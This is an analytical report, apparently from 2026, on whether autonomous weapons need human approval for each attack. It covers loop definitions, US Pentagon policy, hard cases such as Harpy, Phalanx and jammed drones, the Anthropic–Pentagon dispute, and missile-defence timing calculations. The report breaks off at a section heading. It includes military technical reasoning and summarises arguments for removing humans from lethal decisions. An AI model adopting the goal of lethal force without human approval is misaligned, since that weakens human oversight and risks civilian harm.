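# Human approval or full autonomy in weapons: speed, swarms and autonomous opponents

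## What it means for a human to be in, on or out of the loop

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets by itself after a person switches it on. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly guns and missiles that protect ships and bases against incoming fire. More recently, the war in Ukraine has produced small attack drones that can finish a strike on their own when jamming cuts them off from their pilots.

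Some officers, officials and analysts argue that requiring a human to approve each attack becomes a handicap once weapons act in seconds, fight in large groups or face machines that attack without waiting for human approval. Others reply that most of the military gain comes from automating flight, tracking and final steering, so removing the person from the choice of target now adds little and makes weapons less reliable. Both sides use the term "loop" for the cycle in which a weapon and its crew detect something, decide to attack it and attack, but they do not always include the same decision in it.

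### Three arrangements

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) first defines these terms for machines in general. A machine with a human in the loop performs its task for a while, then stops and waits for a person before continuing. With a human on the loop, the machine operates on its own while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, it operates on its own and nobody can step in.

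They then apply the scheme to one task, selecting and attacking particular targets. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only a target, or a specific group of targets, that a person has chosen. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks targets that no person has chosen, but someone monitors it and can halt it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon chooses its targets and nobody can monitor and halt it.

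The general scheme does not fit weapons perfectly. "Stops and waits" accurately describes a drone that sends back a picture and holds off until its operator agrees, but not a homing missile, which leaves the aircraft with its target already chosen. Scharre and Horowitz still count the missile as having a human in the loop, because a person chose what it should hit. Their three arrangements therefore depend both on whether a person chose the particular target and on whether a person can still stop the attack once it is under way.

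| | Someone can still stop or redirect the weapon | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| A person chose the target | Tomahawk Block IV cruise missile, which has a data link for retargeting in flight (human in the loop) | Homing missile that nobody can recall (human in the loop) |
| The weapon chose the target | Phalanx ship gun in automatic mode (human on the loop) | Harpy loitering munition (human out of the loop) |

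Scharre and Horowitz treat a machine's complexity as independent of its relationship to a human controller. Their example is the land mine, a simple mechanical switch that leaves the human entirely out of the loop once someone has armed it. Conversely, a drone may carry elaborate image-recognition software and still do nothing until its operator agrees.

### The functions a machine can take over

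The label "autonomous" is of little use unless it is clear which of a weapon's jobs the machine does. Five jobs matter here. Navigation gets the weapon to the right area. Coordination keeps several weapons out of each other's way and divides the work among them. Target recognition classifies what the sensors detect as tanks, trucks, radars and so on. The engagement decision is the decision to attack a particular target. Terminal guidance steers the weapon over the final distance to a target already chosen.

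Engineers automated several of these long ago. Cruise missiles commonly navigate by comparing the ground below with a stored map. Terminal guidance goes back to the Second World War, when the German Zaunkönig (Wren) torpedo ran straight for 400 metres and then used two underwater microphones to steer towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews found a ship and fired at it, rather than sending the torpedo out to search for one, and the homing device corrected their aim.

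Machines now also do much of the target recognition. Scharre and Horowitz point out that when a fighter pilot attacks an aircraft beyond visual range, a computer identifies the potential target and the pilot has no image of it. The pilot relies on radar data, altitude, speed, the signals by which friendly aircraft identify themselves, and a sense of the wider situation. Scharre and Horowitz still consider the pilot to be in the loop, because the pilot decides whether to attack that aircraft.

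The engagement decision separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons because it determines what the weapon attacks. Recognition informs that decision, while navigation, coordination and terminal guidance carry it out. A machine can do all four while a person still decides what to attack. If the machine also makes the engagement decision, the person chooses only a type of target or an area to search, and learns afterwards what the weapon hit. Recognition errors can mislead the person who decides, and approval based on bad data may be worth little, but the definitions concern only who makes the decision, not its quality.

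### The American directive

When Scharre and Horowitz wrote, few states had written guidelines on autonomy in weapons. The United States was the notable exception, with Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. The Department of Defense's January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

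Under the second definition, a weapon can automate nearly everything and still be semi-autonomous, provided that the operator keeps control over which targets to attack. It may acquire, track and identify potential targets, draw the operator's attention to them, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target at the end.

The US Department of Defense treats "operator-supervised" weapons as a type of autonomous weapon because they select and attack targets without waiting for approval, even though an operator can override them. The ability to stop a weapon affects how strictly officials examine it, but not whether they class it as autonomous.

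These definitions have hardly changed in a decade. The 2012 wording, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced at the time, referred to "a human operator" where the 2023 text has "an operator", but the newer glossary defines an operator as a person. Human Rights Watch (2023) likewise found that the revision preserved the earlier definition. The official definitions resemble the 2015 scheme largely because the same two people worked on both. Scharre, who discusses the revision in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), led the working group behind the 2012 original, and Horowitz oversaw the office that rewrote it.

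A weapon's label affects the approval it needs. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must again approve it before it enters service, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

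Defense Department Directive 3000.09 neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* stressed both points before the 2023 revision, adding that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text does not use it either. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that weapons that choose their own targets can meet. Yet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is true only if the loop includes the decision to launch the weapon, a definition under which nearly every weapon ever made has a human in the loop.

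In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the secretary of defense, 90 days to update the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy and required a review every year after that. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Senator Gallego objected in a letter, warning that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared. The 90 days ran out in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. This report therefore uses the 2023 definitions, which may already have been replaced.

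### Four hard cases

In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz described a radar-homing missile to the interviewer Jordan Schneider. A pilot who believes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target launches the missile. It flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and if the radar is on the roof of a school, the missile hits the school.

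This is a semi-autonomous weapon, partly because of how the pilot uses it. The directive counts missiles that lock on to a target only after launch as semi-autonomous if their users rely on tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. If the pilot had fired the same missile towards an area where a radar might be operating, the missile would have selected its own target and counted as an autonomous weapon, without any change to its hardware.

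The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the early 1990s, works in that second way. It is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target, in this case an enemy radar. Whoever launches it knows that it will attack a radar but not which one. Scharre and Horowitz classed it as out of the loop and believed it was the only loitering munition then in operation that chose its own targets. (The US Navy had a comparable anti-ship missile in the 1980s and gave it up in the 1990s.) In the air, the Harpy and the pilot's missile behave in much the same way. Each detects a radar signal and flies into the source, and no one can call it back. They differ in what the person knew at launch and in how much ground the seeker covers. The distinction is sound, but it is one of degree, because a missile with a longer range and a wider search more closely resembles the Harpy.

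Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that defends ships. When too many missiles are coming in for the crew to handle, an operator can switch it to an automatic mode in which software picks out the threats and fires. It is a supervised autonomous weapon because a sailor can switch that mode off. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing similar defences, and Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 militaries had autonomous weapons.

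Scharre and Horowitz concede that engagements with such systems may be too short for anyone to stop a wrong shot, but the crew, who sit next to the system, can shut it down before it fires at more targets, by physical means if necessary. The official definition also allows for some damage, since it requires that the operator of a supervised weapon be able to step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A person on the loop may therefore be unable to prevent the first mistake but still able to prevent later ones. This makes Phalanx in automatic mode hard to tell from a weapon with the human out of the loop during a single shot, but plainly different over a whole attack.

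The last case is the drone that loses its link. Many Ukrainian attack drones are first-person-view models, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera, and Russian jamming often cuts the signal in the final kilometre. Some now carry software that completes the attack anyway. If the pilot had already picked out a vehicle and the software only follows it, that is terminal guidance, and the drone is semi-autonomous for the same reason as the Wren torpedo. But Horowitz also mentioned that such a drone may hold a library of targets it is allowed to hit. If it loses the link before the pilot has chosen a target, searches the area and dives at whatever matches the library, it has made the engagement decision itself. The two attacks look identical from the outside, and perhaps also in the video afterwards.

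Existing weapons fall on both sides of this line, and some are hard to classify. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the link to the operator. It also describes the drones Ukraine used against Russian airfields in June 2025 as able to fly on without a signal, although operators had selected the final targets on their screens. By this account, both are semi-autonomous. The Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous, which the manufacturer denies. The missing connection alone does not settle the question, because a weapon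 without a link may still be pursuing a target that a person chose.

### One target, a group, or an area

A person can approve more than one target at a time. A pilot facing a group of enemy aircraft may fire several missiles at the group without assigning each a particular plane. The Department of Defense counts this as human selection if the targets form a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks. Approving a general class of targets does not count, and neither does approving a specific model of tank, such as "any T-72".

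A target group can move after a commander approves an attack on it. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another, against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The commander approved a particular group, but the drones must now decide which tanks in the area belonged to it. Because they have only appearance and location to go on, this comes close to attacking any tank nearby. The directive does not specify how tightly bound a group must be or how long an approval remains valid.

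A commander might give a still wider approval, authorising attacks on any armoured vehicle inside a marked area for the next hour. Under the 2023 definitions, a weapon that acts on such an order is autonomous because it selects individual targets from a class. Limits on area and time do not change that. The directive requires both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons to break off or request further input if they cannot complete an attack within the time and area the commander intends. A one-hour authorisation for an empty stretch of desert is nonetheless a more definite decision than one covering a whole province for a day. Whether such approvals are a sensible compromise is a separate question of design.

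A weapon may also have more than one mode. The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous ones by what their makers and users intend them to do, and many modern systems fit both definitions. Just Security cites the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which reportedly can carry out an entire mission alone. Anduril has marketed the drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each attack, which puts the human in the loop. The Department of Defense treats a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous for purposes of review. To judge a particular attack, however, one has to know which mode was on, and that information seldom reaches the public.

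### "Fully autonomous"

"Fully autonomous weapons" is the phrase that dominates public argument, and its meaning is the least stable. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for such weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as explaining that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Horowitz told Schneider that he objected only to the company's vocabulary, not to its position. He thinks people who say "fully autonomous weapons" do everyone a disservice "because nobody knows what they mean".

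Writers use "fully autonomous" in different ways. Scharre and Horowitz, in 2015, called a machine fully autonomous when humans were unable to intervene. Just Security applies the phrase to any weapon that is able and authorised to select and attack targets without human intervention. Read literally, that includes Phalanx even with a sailor standing by. Others reserve the word "autonomous" for machines that learn, or that behave in ways nobody could predict from their code, and neither Phalanx nor the Harpy comes close to meeting that definition.

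Horowitz has used the term "autonomous weapons" in two senses. In 2015 he and Scharre wrote that such weapons, however one defined them, "generally do not exist today", referring to the future machines that campaigners feared. In 2026 he said that dozens of militaries had deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s, this time following the directive's definition, which includes supervised defences.

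In the rest of this report, a fully autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets once activated, with the human out of the loop and so unable to intervene in time. A supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but a person watches and can stop it. By these definitions, the Harpy is fully autonomous, Phalanx in automatic mode is supervised, and a drone that loses its link and follows the vehicle its pilot picked is neither.

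## The argument for removing the human, and the counter-view

The argument against human approval combines four claims about modern combat. Its advocates usually press one or two of them, but together they run as follows:

1. Some engagements leave less time than a person needs to make a decision.
2. A swarm presents more targets at once than people can attend to.
3. Enemies will cut the links between weapons and the people who approve their attacks.
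4. Opponents will let their own weapons attack without approval.
5. Therefore, a force whose weapons wait for approval will lose fights it could have won.

If the claims about speed and swarms are true, a person cannot approve each attack. Someone might still be able to watch the weapon and stop it, so these two claims alone support a human on the loop. Only the claim about broken links supports taking the human out of the loop altogether, because nobody can supervise a weapon they cannot reach. The claim about opponents mostly strengthens the one about speed. Faster enemy weapons shorten the decision window, which is the time left to decide after detection and tracking, before it is too late to act.

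The conclusion also depends on how common such conditions are. A person may be too slow to approve shots at a missile seconds from a ship but have plenty of time to approve an attack on a parked fuel truck.

### Who has made the argument

*Letting Go of the Loop* (Heins, 2018) went furthest in arguing for removing the human. Heins, a US Air Force major, wrote it as a student at the Naval War College and presented it as personal opinion. He held that "true autonomy will require removing the human from the loop", by which he meant that once people had set the mission, they would neither need to control the weapon nor be able to, for at least part of the mission. His main worry was that an opponent might automate killing to act faster than American commanders could react. He argued that the United States would then have to do the same or risk losing.

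Heins's best example is an attack in January 2018, when 13 drones carrying explosives were sent against two Russian bases in Syria and three still exploded when they hit the ground. He reasoned that 1,300 drones with the same success rate would have produced 300 explosions. This supports using cheap weapons in large numbers, but not full autonomy, because drones sent against a base that their owner has picked out are semi-autonomous, however many there are. The example does suggest that the defenders would need to fire automatically, and Heins recommended starting with defensive weapons, which he thought politicians would find easier to accept.

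General John "Mike" Murray headed Army Futures Command, the US Army's modernisation organisation, in 2021. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* (2021) reports that he asked a West Point conference that year to imagine a swarm of a hundred or more drones flying in low and jamming American sensors. He asked whether a person could work out which to shoot first and then "make 100 individual engagement decisions". He also wondered whether a human in the loop was necessary when the target was an uncrewed machine. But for lethal attacks on people, he insisted, "you have to have a human in that decision-making process". American policy, which exempted supervised defences, therefore already allowed most of what he was asking for.

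Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, put the argument bluntly at the Reagan National Defense Forum on 2 December 2023. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he said. He allowed for human supervision, "but if you try to intervene you are going to lose," according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. Defense One's *Humans must be accountable for AI in war, Air Force secretary says* (2023) reported his view that the law applies to people, not machines, and that people would still answer for what military AI did.

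Kendall was thinking of an experiment that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had just briefed him on, in which AI-flown fighters fought human-flown ones. Breaking Defense quoted him as saying that "the AI wins routinely", because the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second for something the AI does in a microsecond. But the human pilots in such a contest have to fly and aim as well as choose what to attack, so the result is weak evidence of how an AI-flown fighter would do if its commander had told it, before the dogfight started, which enemy aircraft to attack. That fighter would be semi-autonomous, but it would turn and shoot just as quickly as a fully autonomous one.

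A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief restated the claim about opponents. It argued that machines can cut the time for observing and assessing a situation to almost nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. Against an adversary who has removed people from that decision, the essay said, human review becomes "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage".

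Most of the essay's evidence comes from computer security. According to one industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. These figures apply poorly to physical combat, where a drone or missile still has to travel to its target and nobody can undo a mistaken strike as they might a faulty software patch. The author recognised much of this, treating lethal attacks as the harder case and dismissing both blanket autonomy and blanket human control as unserious.

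### The counter-view

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, accepted that people are sometimes too slow, but doubted that removing them altogether would gain much. In the same form, his reply runs:

1. A person can approve a target without steering the weapon, so a force can automate flight, tracking and terminal guidance and keep the approval.
2. In many missions, the approval adds little delay.
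3. Where even that delay is too long, the weapon can attack without waiting while a person supervises it.
4. Where the link fails, the weapon can still attack targets that a person chose beforehand.
5. A weapon that malfunctions when nobody can stop it may do far more damage.
6. Therefore, full autonomy is worth the risk only where its military value is very high.

Scharre's crucial claim was that for many applications a human could stay in the loop "without sacrificing much in the way of a time delay". He called the value of supervised defensive weapons "clear" and that of fully autonomous weapons "less clear". He hedged these judgements with "may", offered no measurements of how long approval takes, and was writing before the drone war in Ukraine.

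Both sides can cite C-RAM, a land-based relative of the Phalanx ship gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at military bases. Breaking Defense listed it alongside Murray's remarks as an existing case of automated fire. Scharre used it to show how a human can stay in the loop at high speed. Radars track the incoming round, and software blocks fire near friendly aircraft. An operator then checks that the target really is a rocket or mortar round and presses a button to authorise the shot. If Scharre's account is right, C-RAM is strong evidence that approval can fit into a very short engagement, though it does not show how useful such a brief check is.

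Scharre conceded that speed can make people useless. He compared combat with chess, where at the time teams of people and computers played better than computers alone. In games that allow a player only 30 to 60 seconds, however, he said the human adds nothing and may do harm. He likened this to defence against a mass missile attack. He also expected people to need more and more time to contribute as computers improved, until they added nothing however long they had. If war resembles chess in this way, the counter-view weakens as AI improves. But chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, whereas Scharre valued people in combat chiefly for handling situations that a weapon's designers had not foreseen.

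Scharre assumed that an autonomous weapon would work well under most conditions, and asked how much damage it could do between starting to fail and a person correcting it. If someone must approve each attack, they can stop after the first bad one. Without that check, a faulty weapon might keep firing until it runs out of ammunition, and others of the same type might fail in the same way. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, put the potential interactions between the Patriot air-defence system and friendly forces in the "millions". If each carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces, a major campaign could produce hundreds of such accidents.

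Some still argue for keeping a human in the decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that semi-autonomous operation should be the default and full autonomy an exception for particular missions. It asked Congress to guarantee operators at least five seconds to decide before a lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence.

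ARI also concedes more to the other side than Scharre did. It considers lost communications the strongest case for removing the human, because an autonomous machine can then continue its mission while one that depends on a human "goes inert". That contrast is too sharp, because a missile with an approved target does not go inert when its link fails. The force loses only the chance to attack targets that turn up afterwards. ARI also believes that supervision under pressure turns into automatic agreement, which is a more awkward point for the counter-view. If so, a supervised weapon is a poor substitute for one that waits for human approval.

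Federico Borsari, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He sees autonomy mainly as an aid to particular functions, such as navigation and target identification, and expects machines to take over attacks only in limited settings with good training data and few civilians. He wrote that without well-developed plans for their use, autonomous weapons will bring "only marginal advantages". This criticism concerns how armies adopt the weapons, and better planning could address it.

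Air Force leaders have expressed different views. At a later Reagan forum, Air Force chief of staff General David Allvin said that the future lay in "the most effective human-machine teaming", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Leaders See 'Human-Machine Teams'—Not Robots—as Future of Airpower*.

### Marginal advantage

Much of this disagreement depends on what full autonomy is compared with. Suppose that jamming defeats a hand-flown drone in the last kilometre, while a fully autonomous drone hits its target. A drone with terminal guidance, following a vehicle that its pilot had already selected, might have hit the target too, so removing the human may not account for the whole difference.

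The marginal advantage of full autonomy is what it adds beyond the best semi-autonomous or supervised system for the same mission. The total gain over a remotely piloted weapon therefore has two parts:

total gain = gain from automation that keeps the human + marginal advantage

The only advantage that counts in favour of removing the person is the one a fully autonomous weapon has over a weapon that needs human approval. This advantage can be negative if the fully autonomous weapon makes serious mistakes that a person would have caught.

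Automating the steps before human approval can save far more time than removing the approval. In Project Convergence, a 2020 exercise, the US Army used AI to spot potential targets in satellite images and pass the data to artillery. Murray said this took "tens of seconds", compared with "tens of minutes" for the traditional process, and a person still approved every order before it went to the guns. As an illustration, if the old process took 20 minutes and the new one took 30 seconds, including 10 for approval, automation would save 1,170 seconds with a human still in the loop. Removing the human would save 10 more, less than 1 per cent of the total saving.

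Advocates of full autonomy can reply that those 10 seconds are now a third of the process, and that the share grows as machines speed up the rest. This is The Cipher Brief's point about a cycle that runs at human speed. But the effect of the delay depends more on how long the target will stay put than on either percentage. The 10 seconds make almost no difference if it will stay for five minutes, but they decide whether the attack succeeds if it will disappear in 25 seconds.

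The comparison also has to use a system that could do the job. Assuming a data link that never fails would be as misleading as comparing everything with a hand-flown drone. The table applies the test to situations that Scharre discusses.

| Mission | Best system that keeps a human | What full autonomy would add |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at a base | C-RAM, with an operator approving each target | The moment it takes to check the target and press a button |
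| Stopping a mass missile attack on a ship | Supervised gun or missiles in automatic mode | No faster fire, since the weapon already attacks without waiting |
| Hitting a fixed, approved target after the link fails | Semi-autonomous missile | Nothing |
| Hitting a target that appears after the link fails | Drone with a short-range, jam-resistant link to a controller nearby | Possibly the whole attack, if no such link survives |
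| Defending an uncrewed vehicle that has lost contact | Jamming and other non-lethal defences | Possibly the vehicle's survival |
| Defending a position against people on foot | Weapon that waits for an operator's approval | Very little time, because people run slowly |

Full autonomy could help most when a target or threat appears after a weapon has lost all contact with its controllers. Even then, Scharre thought limited self-defence was easier to justify than attack. He doubted that forces in contested areas would need weapons that hunt for new targets on their own, partly because a controller in a nearby vehicle could often stay in touch. He also considered whether a force might cut the link deliberately to keep hackers out. That would stop them from using the link, but malicious software could still get in during maintenance, and without the link nobody could take back control.

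### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic took a third position, that full autonomy might one day be needed but current models were too unreliable for it. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He added that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability.

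Amodei's objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable and the safeguards existed. Scharre's would remain, because he assumed a weapon that usually works and still wanted someone able to stop it when it failed. Amodei's statement leaves open whether requiring human approval could lose fights.

Horowitz objected only to Anthropic's vocabulary. He told Schneider that large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, were not ready for use in autonomous weapons, which was why he thought the quarrel "so needless". As far as he knew, the Pentagon was not trying to build such weapons with Claude, and Anthropic was worried about a possible future request. The Congressional Research Service likewise found no publicly known use of Claude or any comparable model in an autonomous weapon.

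Horowitz also pointed out that a model running in a remote data centre needs a connection, which a weapon acting on its own generally lacks. The autonomous munition he described to Schneider instead carries a small image classifier trained on something very specific, such as Russian tanks. The failings of chatbots are therefore weak evidence about the reliability of such weapons.

The Pentagon's case concerned who should set the limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials feared that Anthropic might try to restrict them after the company reportedly asked how they were using Claude. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and in late February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. It refused, objecting to domestic mass surveillance as well as to autonomous weapons. According to Fox News, Todd Blanche, the acting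 attorney general, later said that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, accepted that a company may turn down the government's business, but argued that it cannot expect to become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Someone who holds this view can still think that every attack needs human approval, so long as the government makes the rule.

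On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of Pentagon systems. In an April order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a court identified Anthropic's refusal as what prompted the decision. The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, while an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk under the relevant law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

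On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed similar pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

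## Speed: when is a human too slow?

Arguments about speed in combat usually go back to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who described fighting as a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. To observe is to collect information, by eye or by radar. To orient is to work out what it means, such as which dots on a screen are hostile and where they are heading. Someone then decides what to do and does it, which changes the situation and starts the cycle again.

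The claim that the faster side wins comes from comparing two such cycles. If one force completes a cycle in 10 seconds and its opponent takes 30, the first will have acted three times by the time the second acts once, and the second will be responding to a situation that no longer exists. ARI agrees that the faster side "holds a structural advantage" and says AI mainly speeds up the first two steps. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* quotes Bruce Jette, a US Army acquisitions official, as saying of a targeting system for tanks, "It's a lot faster than me." But a machine can do the first two steps for a person who still chooses the target.

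The reasoning also assumes that both sides decide equally well. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, published by the National Defense University in Washington, warns that with AI "speed becomes the dominant factor, while judgment becomes compressed". A force that hits the wrong vehicle in 10 seconds has wasted a weapon and perhaps given away its position. A faster cycle also gains nothing if the situation stays the same in the meantime. For a single engagement, it is more useful to ask how much time is left before a deadline, such as a missile hitting the ship or a target driving out of sight.

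### The decision window

For a defender facing an incoming missile, the time left for deciding is:

decision window = (detection distance ÷ closing speed) − tracking time − response time

Tracking time is the time sensors need to confirm that an object is real and work out its course. Response time covers everything the defender must do after the decision, including launching a missile and waiting for it to reach the attacker at a safe distance. Engineers often use "reaction time" for the whole interval between detection and launch, of which the human decision is only one part. *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (Ousborne, 1993) uses the term this way and argues that improving detection, reaction time or the defending missile alone would not be enough. A slow defending missile, for instance, may meet the attacker so close to the ship that debris still hits the ship.

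Ships detect sea-skimming missiles only at short range because the missiles fly a few metres above the water, where the curve of the Earth hides them. A standard approximation puts the radar horizon, in kilometres, at 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. For an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, that is about 28 km. A more powerful radar on the same mast barely extends this range. Saab's Sea Giraffe 4A has a theoretical range of about 400 km, but Shephard Media's *Euronaval 2018* (2018) put its practical limit on a ship at around 35 km. A radar on an aircraft can detect the missile from farther away, which gives a person or a machine more time to decide.

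A missile that appears 28 km away arrives in about 93 seconds at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, and in about 33 seconds at 850 metres per second. The higher speed is realistic. RANE's *United States* (2008) describes the SS-N-27, a late Soviet design whose final stage covers the last 10 miles in just over 20 seconds.

Only part of the time to impact is available for deciding. Suppose that tracking takes 10 seconds and the defending missile needs 12 to launch and reach its target. That leaves 71 seconds to decide for the slower attacker and 11 for the faster one. The faster missile has less than three times the speed but leaves less than a sixth of the decision time, because the same 22 seconds come out of a shorter total.

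Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which helped the US Navy develop its Ship Self-Defense System to link a ship's radars to its guns and missiles, did a similar calculation. In *Integrated Ship Defense*, Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001) assumed a shorter horizon of about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) and a missile travelling half a nautical mile per second, which gives 20 seconds to impact. They wrote that a manual decision typically takes 15 seconds and concluded that a person could not be part of the process. They did not explain the 15-second figure, but even a decision in half that time would leave little more than 12 seconds for tracking, launch and interception.

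A delay can do harm even when it fits inside the window, because it uses up time for further shots. If each shot has a probability p of stopping a missile, and the shots succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n shots stops it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each shot has an 80 per cent chance of stopping a missile, three shots stop it 99.2 per cent of the time and two stop it 96 per cent. Losing one shot to a slow decision therefore makes the missile five times as likely to get through. If four missiles attack and the ship loses one shot at each, the chance that at least one hits rises from 3 per cent to 15 per cent. Prengaman and colleagues thought ships typically needed about three attempts at each missile, so losing one is serious. In practice, the loss may matter less than the formula implies, since whatever made the first shot miss could also make the others miss.

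How much a delay matters depends on the missile's speed and the distance at which it is detected. Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, give the example of a missile travelling at the speed of sound that a radar detects 56 km away. During a reaction time of 10 seconds, it travels 3.43 km, about 6 per cent of that distance. The faster sea-skimmer would travel 8.5 km in the same time, or 30 per cent of the distance at which it first appeared.

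### Guns, missiles and advance permission

Last-ditch guns are the clearest case where a human is too slow. On 30 January 2024, the Phalanx gun on the American destroyer USS Gravely shot down a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni militia then attacking ships in the Red Sea. Lendon reported in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* that the missile came within about a mile. Tollast (2024) put the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 km/h in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, so this one was about 5 seconds away. A supersonic missile at that distance would have been 2 seconds away. Kunstmann (2025) describes these guns in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, as "created for automated responses that exceed human reaction times".

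The crew can still decide beforehand whether the gun may fire by itself. In the Ship Self-Defense System, officers do this by setting rules for each sector around the ship. In one example from Prengaman and colleagues, the ship may automatically launch two missiles at an unidentified aircraft or missile moving at 500 knots or more, while decoys stay in a semi-automatic mode. Officers can also choose a more "sensitive" setting, which lets the ship respond to a less certain radar track at a slightly higher risk of firing at nothing.

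The designers then set the acceptable rate of mistaken automatic missile launches at a tenth of the acceptable rate for mistaken gunfire, and kept the actual numbers classified. They also acknowledged that responding faster risked a false engagement "with little or no time for intervention". In later trials against supersonic targets, the system ran fully automatically on an uncrewed test ship.

These rules let people decide carefully about a class of objects hours before any particular one appears. This is a form of control, but people don't approve each attack, so a ship that fires under such rules is still using supervised autonomy.

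High speed alone does not rule out human approval either. In a 60 Minutes broadcast, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said Houthi anti-ship ballistic missiles flew at about five times the speed of sound and a destroyer's captain had "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot one down. Commander Justin Smith, captain of USS Mason, said the crew could see such missiles one to two minutes out, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. A ballistic missile climbs high above the horizon, so a ship can detect it much farther away than a sea-skimmer. The Mason and three other American warships had shot down more than a dozen of these missiles. People were evidently approving shots at missiles faster than any sea-skimmer described above, though neither officer explained how much the software did or how often a captain ran out of time.

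### How long people need

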